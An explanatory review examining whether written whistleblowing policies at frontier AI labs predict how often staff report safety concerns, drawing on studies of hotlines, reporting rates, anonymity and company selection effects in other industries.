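# Do whistleblowing policies at frontier AI labs predict whether staff report safety concerns?

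## What counts as reporting a safety concern, and what would it mean for a policy to predict it?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, by a current or former worker, to a person or body able to act on it. It matters at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of what could go wrong with those models is visible only from inside, and employees who speak up are one of the few sources of information beyond what the companies themselves disclose. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), most of what outsiders learn about these companies comes from disclosures the companies choose or are obliged to make.

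Several labs have a whistleblowing policy, meaning written rules on what staff may report, to whom, and how the company will protect them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports how companies answered when asked about theirs. OpenAI pointed to a public document, xAI and Anthropic said they had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. Whether a policy helps outsiders predict how often staff raise safety concerns depends a good deal on what counts as a report.

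### Internal and external reporting

Researchers commonly use the definition of whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). It describes whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. In this account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to persuade someone who has it, so complaining to a friend who can't do anything about it does not count.

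Internal reporting means raising a concern inside the organisation, with a manager, compliance staff, a hotline or the board. External reporting means taking it to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Scholars in the 1980s disagreed over whether internal reporting was whistleblowing. Some counted only external reports, while others also counted internal complaints that went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both kinds because nobody had yet compared them, and because telling anyone may threaten an organisation by showing that somebody knows about the problem.

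Whistleblowers also tend to report internally before they report externally. According to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), three-quarters of the recipients of whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the matter at work. Award recipients are a small and unusually successful group, so the share among all whistleblowers could be quite different.

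Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing requires the observer to think the organisation has exceeded its accepted authority. It therefore excludes people who merely suggest improvements to decisions they dislike, which Near and Miceli treat as another form of dissent. That exclusion makes sense for fraud but fits AI safety concerns poorly.

### How a safety concern differs from misconduct

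Misconduct is a breach of a rule, such as falsifying accounts or harassing a colleague. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that an AI system, or a decision about it, could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a post by former OpenAI employee Saunders, defines a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it later. The word "argument" fits because colleagues can disagree about the risk. One researcher may think the tests on a new model missed an obvious way of misusing it, while a colleague with the same results thinks the remaining risk is small. Neither has done anything wrong, and launching the model is the company's decision. By Near and Miceli's test, the first researcher's objection looks more like a suggestion than whistleblowing, unless the researcher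 comes to see the launch as illegitimate, for example because the company skipped a test it had publicly promised.

Even that may be legal. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may clearly pose a risk yet break no existing law. Current and former lab employees had complained of the same gap in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. A California law on frontier AI has since narrowed the gap in that state.

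Uncertainty about the facts probably also makes people more reluctant to report concerns. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), which used a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations, found that people who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the matter serious. A worry about what a model might do after release can be serious but rest on weak evidence.

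OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines misconduct and AI safety concerns separately and handles them differently. Investigators look into credible allegations of misconduct. Safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who want to take a concern further can go to the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. The review that follows checks that the right decision-makers had enough information, and the policy states that it is not a formal investigation. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. An intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, but the policy's examples of safety concerns include non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for managing dangerous model capabilities. Someone who notices a skipped test may not know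 whether it was skipped on purpose, and so may not know which category it falls into.

So we should expect a lot of reporting at a lab to happen in launch reviews, chat threads and comments on draft documents, and never reach a hotline's log. Some of it is part of people's jobs. Near and Miceli noted that internal auditors and ombudsmen have a duty to report wrongdoing, and a lab's testers are in a similar position. A tester who writes in a memo that a model failed a safety test is raising a concern internally, though nobody would call it whistleblowing.

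### From a written policy to a report

A policy's existence is easily confused with staff knowing about it, believing it and using it. These differences probably matter because, in Near and Miceli's model, people who observe wrongdoing are likely to act only if they know where to report it and believe that reporting will achieve something. They also weigh the possible harm to themselves. The hope of achieving something may matter more than safety from reprisal. When the Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency, surveyed federal employees around 1980, about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among their two most important motives, and about 40% put protection from retaliation there. A policy that promises protection may therefore leave the larger concern unaddressed if staff doubt that anyone will act on a report.

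Outsiders can easily check only one of the four, whether a policy exists. When AIWI rated six labs on transparency, all six had disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published the text, and none had published figures on how the system was working.

AIWI interviewed and anonymously surveyed current and former lab workers about what they knew and believed about their company's whistleblowing system. A large share of those interviewed did not know about or understand the system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, even learning about the channel carried a risk. AIWI campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies and gives no sample sizes, so its findings are decent evidence that these problems exist but a poor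 guide to how common they are.

Even with a good policy, staff can drop out at each step between noticing a problem and reporting it. At a lab with an exemplary policy, 100 people might notice a problem. If 60 know of the reporting channel, half of those think using it would do any good, and two-thirds of that half go through with it, 20 people use the channel. A lab with a mediocre policy that everyone has read and trusts could easily do better. People can also report without any policy, by telling a manager who listens. Use of the channel is therefore not the same as reporting, and it may even fall as staff find it easier to raise concerns in ordinary conversation.

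### Counts and rates

A good policy ought to raise the reporting rate, which is the number of people who reported a problem divided by the number who noticed one. Bjørkelo and Bye's *On the Appropriateness of Research Design* explains how researchers in the Merit Systems Protection Board tradition measure it. They ask employees whether they have seen any of a list of wrongdoings in the past 12 months, which was the most serious, and whether they reported it to someone in a position to receive the complaint. This method also captures the "silent observers", who saw something and told no one, and whom a company would miss if it only counted incoming reports.

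Two invented labs show how much difference this makes.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| People who noticed a problem | 60 | 20 |
| People who reported it | 30 | 18 |
| People who stayed silent | 30 | 2 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 90% |

Lab A has more reports, but lab B has the better reporting rate. Someone who saw only the counts could not tell whether A has the healthier culture or is the more dangerous place. Dividing by headcount does not help. If each lab employs 1,000 people, A still has 30 reports per thousand staff and B has 18.

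Hotline figures could mislead even more. Suppose that 24 of A's reporters used the hotline because their managers had dismissed their concerns, while 15 of B's 18 raised theirs in a meeting and 3 used the hotline. The published figures would be 24 for A and 3 for B. In its list of figures that companies should publish, AIWI similarly remarks that a low number of reports is not necessarily good.

The rate can also mislead, because a policy can change how many people notice problems. If lab B trained its staff to recognise problems, and 40 people then noticed one and 28 reported it, its rate would drop from 90% to 70% even though ten more people had come forward. Both the number who reported and the rate are therefore necessary, and calculating the rate requires asking staff whether they noticed a problem.

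### What people say they would do

Asking staff whether they would report a safety concern is also an imperfect measure, because what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), an experimenter in Amsterdam asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting other students for a frightening study of sensory deprivation. Students who thought the study unethical could report it anonymously to the university's research committee, using forms and a mailbox in the next room. About 77% of the students wrote the statement, 14% refused, and 9% reported the experimenter. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, 64.5% said they would blow the whistle and fewer than 4% said they would comply.

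Few students used the reporting channel in that room, although it was visible and anonymous. They had seven minutes to act and a stern stranger in charge, so the 9% is weak evidence of what engineers would do with months to think and colleagues to consult. The gap between the two groups is the more useful finding.

Workplace data show a smaller gap in the same direction. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected a serious fraud at their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report one. On a scale from 1 to 5, where actual reporters scored 5 and silent observers scored 1, people who had faced a real decision averaged 2.70 and those imagining one averaged 3.35. Each extra point of fear of retaliation went with a drop of 0.32 on the scale for real decisions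 and 0.08 for imagined ones, though one of Oelrich's alternative analyses did not confirm the difference. People seem to underestimate how much fear will affect them when they face a real decision.

Researchers disagree about how much people's stated intentions to report reveal about actual reporting. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with intending to report differ from those associated with reporting. Oelrich compared both in a single survey and concluded that mostly the same factors matter and that only the size of their effects differs. Oelrich's comparison is cleaner, but it covers only fraud and corruption, where there is usually a rule to point to. For disputed safety judgements, high scores on "I would speak up" are much weaker evidence of actual reporting than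 they appear.

### What "predict" asks for

A policy predicts reporting if knowing the policy improves one's guess about the reporting rate. In Oelrich's survey, for example, the averages imply that roughly 42% of the people who had faced a real case reported it, so guessing that everyone stayed silent would be right about 58% of the time. A statistical model using fear of retaliation, the company's compliance measures and personal details such as age and rank was right 71.6% of the time. The gain of about 14 points probably overstates the predictive value of that information, because Oelrich fitted and tested the model on the same respondents. The model also used compliance measures that employees knew about or expected their company to enforce, and the text of a policy is a less direct clue to whether they will report.

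A policy predicts reporting if it helps an outsider estimate a lab's reporting rate. Suppose the average rate across labs were 60%. If labs with detailed, protective policies averaged 75% and the others 50%, an outsider could estimate a lab's rate more accurately by reading its policy. Reading it would not help if both groups averaged 60%.

A policy can predict reporting without causing it. A company whose managers already welcome bad news may both write a better policy and hear more concerns. Its policy would then be a fair predictor of reporting, but a rival that copied it word for word might see no change. Trouble at a company can also lead it to publish a policy. OpenAI published its policy after revelations about its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticising the company, and AIWI describes similar publication after scandal at Volkswagen. If trouble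 prompts companies to publish, the best policies could belong to some of the companies where staff have had most reason to keep quiet.

Measuring the supposed predictors after people have reported can confuse cause and effect. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near that Bjørkelo and Bye re-examined, employees who had reported outside the organisation perceived a higher risk of retaliation than those who had stayed silent. The survey reached people after they had acted, so some of the external whistleblowers may have expected retaliation because they had already suffered it. The result therefore doesn't show that fear fails to deter reporting. Bjørkelo and Bye, who searched the literature in 2012, knew of no published field study that had measured the predictors first and the reporting afterwards. At a lab, that would mean grading the policy and asking staff what they know and believe about it,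 then finding out a year later how many of those who noticed a problem had raised it.

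## In other industries, do written whistleblowing policies go with more internal reporting?

In other industries, written whistleblowing policies go with more internal reporting, but only weakly, and much of the evidence comes from the managers who run the policies. Researchers have mostly compared companies at a single point in time rather than measuring policies first and reporting later. Companies that write good policies also tend to differ in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in reporting.

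### What executives said about their own policies

The most direct comparison of companies with and without a policy is more than thirty years old. *The internal disclosure policies of private-sector employers* (Barnett, Cochran and Taylor, 1993) surveyed 208 American human resources executives at companies with a formal policy on internal disclosure and 92 at companies without one. Executives at companies with a policy reported a higher level of internal disclosures. They also said that internal disclosures rose and external disclosures fell after their company introduced the policy. All of these differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them, but they were not necessarily large.

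The before-and-after answers are more interesting because they compare each company with itself, so lasting differences between companies can't explain them. But the executives were relying on memory, and human resources departments often run the policies whose effects the executives were judging. A new policy also tends to come with training, announcements and sometimes a new boss, any of which could increase reporting.

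The fall in external reports also makes internal reporting harder to interpret. If a policy persuades an accountant to call the compliance office rather than a newspaper, internal reports rise but the number of people who spoke up stays the same. *The use of whistle-blowing to detect fraud* (Lee, 2014) found a similar pattern in cases of alleged financial misconduct that had reached the press. Someone was less likely to have taken the case outside the company if the company had an internal reporting policy. Because the sample included only cases that had come to light, the result describes where people reported and leaves out everyone who stayed silent.

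*Internal Voice Mechanisms and Communication From Employees About Ethical Issues* (Barnett and Cochran, 1994), a follow-up, looked only at the 208 companies with policies and examined whether the policies' contents mattered. Executives ticked the channels their company offered, such as the immediate superior, an ombudsman, an ethics committee or an anonymous hotline, and rated the number of concerns employees raised from 1 ("no disclosures") to 5 ("very many"). The average company had about three channels, but 28 companies listed none, which made Barnett and Cochran wonder how comprehensive those policies were.

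Companies with more channels had more disclosures, but the correlation was only 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.24, for having a hotline or suggestion scheme that let people stay anonymous. Given the spread of ratings, that is a difference of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Channels outside the chain of command that required people to give their names showed no benefit.

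Barnett and Cochran acknowledged that the relationships were weak and that companies could have set up channels because they were already receiving many complaints. Company size may also have inflated the results, because their analysis did not adjust for it. About a fifth of the companies had more than 5,000 employees, and an executive at one of those would probably hear more complaints than an executive at a company of 600, whatever the policy. Larger companies probably also had more channels.

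Surveying executives leaves a larger gap because they can't count the employees who noticed something and kept quiet. Their answers are closer to a rough count of reports than to a reporting rate.

### Which companies write fuller policies

Even if the executives were right that companies with policies hear more from their staff, the reason may be that good companies both write policies and hear more. There is some evidence that well-governed companies write fuller policies.

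Lee and Fargher (2013), in *Companies’ Use of Whistle-Blowing to Detect Fraud*, measured how much detail large Australian companies published about their whistleblowing arrangements. Policies were more detailed at companies that allowed anonymous reports, gave whistleblowers organisational support, had more external directors on the audit committee, or had a few large shareholders. Hotlines were more common at larger companies and at those also listed in the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to set up whistleblowing channels. In a later thesis, Lee concluded that strong internal governance and an ethical environment lead companies to write these policies.

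None of this measures whether staff reported anything. Lee and Fargher warned that a published policy "could simply be symbolic". They could not tell whether companies that published nothing had a private policy, and some of the companies they contacted would not say. Anyone comparing AI labs that keep their policies private has the same difficulty. The findings about governance are not very firm either, because when Lee and Fargher used only companies in the index of Australia's 100 largest, the estimates were similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

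A made-up example shows how much this kind of selection could matter. Suppose that half of 100 companies are well run and that policies have no effect on reporting. Staff report 70% of the problems they notice at the well-run companies and 40% at the others. If 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the badly run ones write a policy, the companies with policies will average 64% and those without will average 46%, an 18-point gap due entirely to which companies chose to write one.

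Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a policy adds ten points to reporting at every company that adopts one, but companies mostly adopt them after a scandal. If 40 of the badly run companies and only 10 of the well-run ones have a policy, reporting now averages 56% at companies with policies and 64% at the others. A researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that policies discourage reporting.

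A policy that is only a sign of good management can still predict reporting, but it would do so at AI labs only if they write policies for much the same reasons as the companies in these studies. Labs that write them because of a new law or embarrassing press coverage could have excellent policies that are a poor guide to how managers treat bad news.

### When the law requires a policy

A legal requirement removes some of this selection, because companies that would never have chosen to write a policy have to write one. Australia introduced such a requirement for public and large private companies in January 2020. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), a guide based on a large Australian and New Zealand research project, described it as the first law in the world to require private companies to have a truly comprehensive whistleblowing policy.

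Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), has since asked 134 companies how many disclosures they received through their whistleblowing channels between July 2024 and June 2025. They received 8,095 in total, and 13 companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of these. Thirty companies (22%) received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. The median was 0.22 disclosures per 100 employees. Almost all of these companies presumably had a policy because of the legal duty to have one, so having a policy can explain hardly any of the differences between them.

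Reporting varied widely by industry, with a median of 1.40 reports per 100 employees in mining and 0.12 in healthcare and social assistance. Companies with a dedicated reporting webpage also received more reports, and ASIC split these figures by company size.

| Employees | Median disclosures per 100 employees, with a reporting webpage | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
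| 2,500 to 4,999 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| All companies | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The gap across all companies is 0.27, but among companies of similar size it is between 0.15 and 0.20. Part of the gap therefore reflects company size, since big companies are more likely to have a webpage. The remaining gap is still large in relative terms. The webpage itself may cause it, or more careful managers may both build webpages and do other things that encourage reporting. ASIC didn't separate these explanations, and the companies reported their own figures.

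These counts also cover only reports made through official channels, so a webpage might raise them only by drawing in concerns that staff would otherwise have taken to a manager. ASIC noted that a company with no disclosures may be resolving problems early and informally.

Most of the disclosures were very different from a concern about a dangerous AI model. On average, companies said that only 39% of them qualified for legal protection as whistleblowing, and 68% of companies named workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances as the most common subject. An AI lab could likewise receive many hotline reports that are mainly about problems with managers.

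A better test would be to check whether reporting rose more at Australian companies that the law required to write their first policy in 2020 than at companies that already had one. ASIC's figures start more than four years too late for this comparison.

### Companies whose staff use the hotline more

If policies are easy to write and hard to interpret, records of what staff submitted might be a better guide. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from a provider that runs whistleblowing systems for more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data include how many reports each company received, how thoroughly managers reviewed them and how the reviews ended.

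*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes the main results from an earlier working-paper version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely companies differ) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over the following three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies that used the system more did not have more reports to regulators.

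Stubben and Welch argued from this evidence that a high number of reports is a good sign. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, but they should have had more if reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong. In their view, every company has problems, and reports help managers find out about them early enough to act. The argument is sensible, and the evidence is better than most in this field because the lawsuit data don't come from the hotline.

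The selection problem remains. The heavier users were more profitable, and among large and mid-sized companies, the better-governed ones used their systems more. Such companies might well attract fewer lawsuits even if nobody ever called the hotline, and statistical adjustments can account only for differences that researchers can measure. Companies that appeared to be managing their earnings, meaning that they used accounting choices to make profits look better, had fewer reports. Stubben and Welch suggested that such companies may not want to promote a whistleblowing system, or that an active system may prevent the manipulation.

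Every company in the data already had a reporting system from the same provider, so the study can't show whether having one brings in more reports. Stubben and Welch also didn't grade the written policies. Their results do give reason to doubt that a lab reporting 40 internal concerns is in worse shape than a lab reporting four. The lab reporting 40 may be in better shape, although with only a handful of labs, a single bad year at one of them could easily reverse the pattern.

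### What individual employees say

Employee surveys can reach people who saw wrongdoing and did not report it, a group that executives and hotline records miss. But many of these surveys ask what people would do rather than what they did.

Studies that measure people's intention to report probably overstate the effect of policies. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran collected 193 correlations from earlier studies and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to actual whistleblowing. A policy that appears to make people much more willing to report may therefore have a smaller effect when they face actual wrongdoing at work.

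Most research since then has continued to rely on intentions. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies with more than 289,000 participants. In 54% of the studies, participants responded to a hypothetical scenario, while 32% covered general views about whistleblowing and only 14% dealt with past events. The review sorted the influences it found into 119 themes, including policies and procedures, legal protection, and previous incidents. The number of themes doesn't show how much each one matters, but it suggests that many other things could account for a difference between two companies. Findings conflicted even on gender, with five studies finding that women were more willing to report and seven finding that men were.

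A policy can affect staff only if they know about it and believe it. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) examined both, using a large 2010 survey of US federal employees and a smaller one of 132 government staff in Indonesia. It measured whether employees agreed that their organisation protected people against reprisals, and whether the organisation had taught them how to report anonymously and what rights they would have. It did not measure whether an agency had a policy.

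Among the American employees, willingness to report had a correlation of about 0.20 with belief in protection and about 0.23 with having received this education. Belief in protection can therefore account for about 4% of the variation in willingness to report, and education for about 5% (the squares of the correlations). These shares can't simply be added together, because employees who remembered the education were also much more likely to feel protected. Everyone answered all the questions in one questionnaire, so generally contented employees may have given favourable answers throughout, which would raise the correlations. People also said they would be more willing to report a contractor than their own supervisor, so their answers depended partly on who had done wrong.

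Brown and the other researchers on the Australian and New Zealand project did ask about real events, in a survey of 17,778 people in 46 organisations. Of the 7,326 who had seen wrongdoing at their current or a previous workplace, 74% in the public sector and 69% in business and non-profit organisations had reported the most serious case. Most studies find that only about half of people who see wrongdoing report it.

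The whistleblowing programmes at these organisations may not account for the extra 20 points or so. Brown cautioned that the sample probably consisted mostly of organisations already committed to whistleblowing. An organisation that volunteers for a study of how it treats whistleblowers is unlikely to punish them. Its policy, its managers' behaviour and its willingness to take part could all stem from the same attitude, so we can't tell from the headline figure how much the policy itself contributed.

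### How much a policy explains beyond culture

No study cleanly separates the effect of a policy from the effects of a company's other characteristics. Barnett, Cochran and Taylor came closest, since they measured both whether a company had a policy and how responsive its managers were to employees' concerns. Having a policy was significantly associated with internal disclosures, while responsiveness was only marginally significant. Taken at face value, this suggests that having a policy matters more than how managers respond.

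There is good reason to doubt that reading, because executives were rating their own management team. In the 1994 analysis, they gave it an average of 4.02 out of 5 for responsiveness, and most of the scores were close together. If nearly every company scores high, the scores can't distinguish responsive management teams from unresponsive ones, and responsiveness will seem unimportant even if it is decisive. Employees might have scored the same managers quite differently. Barnett and Cochran cited earlier research, some of it by Miceli and Near, that linked internal whistleblowing to how responsive the organisation seemed to be.

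Even with management responsiveness included, the 1994 analysis accounted for only 8% of the variation in disclosures. The number of channels contributed a little under 3%, an anonymous channel about the same, and responsiveness less than 1%. The remaining 92% came from factors the survey didn't cover or from measurement error. A single executive's rating on a five-point scale is imprecise, and imprecise measurements usually make relationships look weaker than they are. But the same executive supplied both measures in each correlation, which tends to make relationships look stronger. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

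These results are too weak to support confident predictions about a particular company. Suppose policy quality had a correlation of 0.2 with the reporting rate, and reporting rates had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across companies. Learning that a company's policy was one standard deviation better than average would then raise the estimate of its reporting rate by about 3 points, say from 60% to 63%.

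A policy could even reduce reporting. According to an article in the *Journal of Accountancy*, companies can run a fraud-reporting programme in ways that make employees less willing to report. Policies also rarely operate alone, and an economists' review in *IZA World of Labor* advises firms that want to encourage whistleblowing to consider a wide range of measures as well as an ethical culture. Nicholls and colleagues thought a combined approach might make people more willing to report, but said researchers still had to test it.

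Requiring staff to report concerns may matter as much as protecting them when they do. Barnett and Cochran cited a 1992 study by Trevino and Victor, which suggested that ethics codes may increase internal reporting when they make it part of everyone's job. Employees with a duty to report have less need to explain to colleagues why they did it. It would be easy for a lab to add such a duty and for outsiders to look for it. But the study concerned breaches of ethics, where people can usually agree that a colleague did something wrong. It is less clear that a duty would help when the question is whether a model is safe enough to release.

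## Do reporting channels work as written, and which features make staff use them?

Most reporting channels at large companies work, although about one company in five has at least one faulty channel. The evidence on which features make staff use a channel is weaker, because much of it comes from experiments that ask people what they would do or from companies that sell hotlines. Seeing the company act on earlier reports probably matters to staff at least as much as technical features such as anonymity.

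### What happened when a researcher tried the hotlines

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tried to use the hotlines of 250 companies drawn at random from 685 large and mid-sized companies listed in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required all of them to have a working channel for anonymous reports about accounting. Soltes called the phone numbers and followed the web links, most of which came from the companies' codes of conduct.

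Forty-nine companies, about 20% of the sample, had at least one obstacle to reporting. Soltes could not test another 19, because some companies kept their hotline details behind a staff login, so the share among the companies tested was 21%. The most common obstacle was a web link to the general site of the contractor that ran the hotline, where staff would learn only that they should ask their company for the right address. Thirteen reporting pages were incomplete or did not work, messages to four e-mail addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. One company's e-mail channel for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

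Thirty-three of the companies' codes of conduct (13%) discouraged anonymity, for example by warning that the company might be unable to investigate a report without a name. This was more common at companies with more recent legal violations. But broken channels, which an outsider could not have identified from the policy, were more common at companies that seemed to have stronger financial controls. Soltes suspected that many hotlines had worked at first and then stopped working without anyone noticing.

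Soltes then sent four invented inquiries, using only web forms and e-mail because phone operators varied in how well they wrote a concern down. Each inquiry therefore reached between 152 and 164 companies rather than all 250. They asked what to do in these situations:

- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for a school event and may later vote on the company's zoning.
- A supervisor suggests holding back invoices to stay within the quarter's budget.
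- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, which disadvantages an employee who abstains for religious reasons.

Companies closed 64 of the 638 inquiries (almost exactly 10%) without a reply or left them unanswered for two weeks. The draft reports that more than 90% of firms responded in good time, and the published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), reports that about 10% did not. Both versions put the share of companies with obstacles at one-fifth.

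Most prompt replies were requests for more details, and the substantive replies varied a lot. Of the 46 companies that answered the car park question outright, about half said yes and half said no. One approved it as good stewardship of the community, while another refused because its anti-bribery policy prohibited it. Some companies saw the invoices as possible financial fraud, and others saw them as ordinary cash management. Respondents who signed their names were more likely to call the matter serious (18% against 4%). Company size, age and record of violations explained little of the variation, so Soltes thought that the people and processes handling the reports probably mattered more. Likewise, a concern about whether a model's safety tests were adequate could easily get a different answer depending on who reads it.

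Soltes sent no follow-up messages, so the study does not show what companies did after replying. Even when a hotline works, the company may not investigate the reports properly. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. One theft scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

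The inquiries were also easier to answer than many real reports, since they asked for advice about something that might happen and accused nobody senior. The study did not measure whether employees trusted the hotlines enough to use them. Someone could repeat its first half on a lab's hotline, such as OpenAI's Integrity Line, by checking that the link and phone number worked, but this would show little beyond whether staff could reach the hotline.

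### How few concerns reach a hotline

Hotlines receive a small share of the concerns that staff raise. The Ethics Resource Center is an American nonprofit that surveys employees about ethics at work. Its *Blowing the Whistle on Workplace Misconduct* (2010) found that 3% of those who reported misconduct in 2009 used a company hotline. About 46% went to their supervisor, 29% to higher management and 4% outside the company. In the center's 2011 survey, 5% of people used the hotline for a first report and 9% for a second report of the same problem. Some people seem to turn to the hotline after an ordinary conversation has failed.

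More recent figures show the same preference for managers. The EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022) summarises data from 2021 in which 44% of those who reported had told a supervisor, 27% another manager, 25% an ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people told more than one of these. An ethics department may receive reports by phone, e-mail or in person, so the 25% does not measure hotline use.

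If the share of concerns that staff report through a hotline rose from 3% to 5%, the hotline's count would increase by two-thirds, even if staff raised no more concerns in total.

The best-known benchmark for hotline use is the *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines. It covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest on record and up from 1.57 the year before. Across all employees, the rate was about 3.1 per 100, so some organisations had a far higher rate than the median. The median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, and the median case took 28 days to close, up from 21 a year earlier.

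At NAVEX's median rate, a lab with 2,000 employees would receive 33 reports a year. Having fewer would not be a good reason to judge a lab harshly, because the largest category in NAVEX's data is workplace conduct, and ASIC's median for Australian companies was only 0.22. Some of the difference between the two medians probably comes from what each source counted. NAVEX's figures can include concerns raised in person and logged later, and organisations that record every channel have higher rates than those that record only some. NAVEX's customers have also chosen to pay for a reporting system, and the company has an interest in presenting a high number of reports as a sign of health, though Stubben and Welch's finding that heavier users faced fewer lawsuits gives that view some independent support.

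### Anonymity

Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, and many hotline users choose it. In 2016, 58% of the reports in NAVEX's data were anonymous, according to Soltes. But an anonymous channel can divert reports from other channels as well as bring in new ones. *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (Kaplan and Schultz, 2007) found that when an anonymous channel existed, people were less likely to say they would use channels that required their name.

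Recipients may also take anonymous reports less seriously. The Journal of Accountancy's *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (2014) describes a study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies, who considered anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. Investigators can't easily ask an unknown person for more evidence, so many web systems let the reporter log back in with a PIN and password to exchange messages with the company. Experimental evidence suggests that these exchanges can narrow the credibility gap between anonymous and named reports.

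Even when the technology hides a reporter's name, managers may be able to work out who made the report. If six people worked on a model's biosecurity tests and a report describes an error in them, managers will have at most six suspects. Colleagues may also know that someone is thinking of reporting. According to the Insurance Journal (2024), 54% of hotline users in a global survey by the accounting firm EY said they had faced pressure not to report. EY did not say who applied the pressure or whether the users had reported anonymously.

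*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity: the source of the Panama Papers, Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner and Thomas Tamm, who told the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme. All four took their information to journalists or publishers, so their cases provide little evidence about anonymous hotlines inside companies. Manning and Winner were later identified.

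Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to their sample, since named whistleblowers make better news stories, and to the stress whistleblowers are under when deciding what to do. The contrast with NAVEX's 58% supports the first explanation, so the low figure is not evidence that staff don't care about anonymity. Between 57% and 67% of the sample suffered retaliation, so most had something to gain from hiding their names.

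### Who receives the report

Most large companies hire outside contractors to run their hotlines. Contractors answered more than 90% of the phone hotlines that Soltes tested and ran nearly all the reporting websites. Many compliance specialists consider this good practice, because an outside operator can protect a caller's identity and is available at any hour.

Experiments cast doubt on whether having an outsider run a hotline encourages reporting. Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009), in *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions*, compared two anonymous hotlines, one run by the company and one with stronger safeguards, including outside administration. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants were more willing to report fraud to the company's hotline. Because the two hotlines differed in several ways, a second experiment changed only who ran the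 hotline, and participants again preferred the company's own. The *Journal of Accountancy* attributes this to a preference for keeping problems within the organisation, since employees may see a contractor as an outsider even when it works for their employer.

That preference did not hold in a later experiment with lower-level employees, who were more willing to report when an outside party ran the channel. The outside channel also weakened their tendency to stay silent when others had seen the same thing. The results may conflict because participants differed in how much they trusted their own company, in which case the right choice would vary by lab. All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't establish how much an outside channel changes actual reporting.

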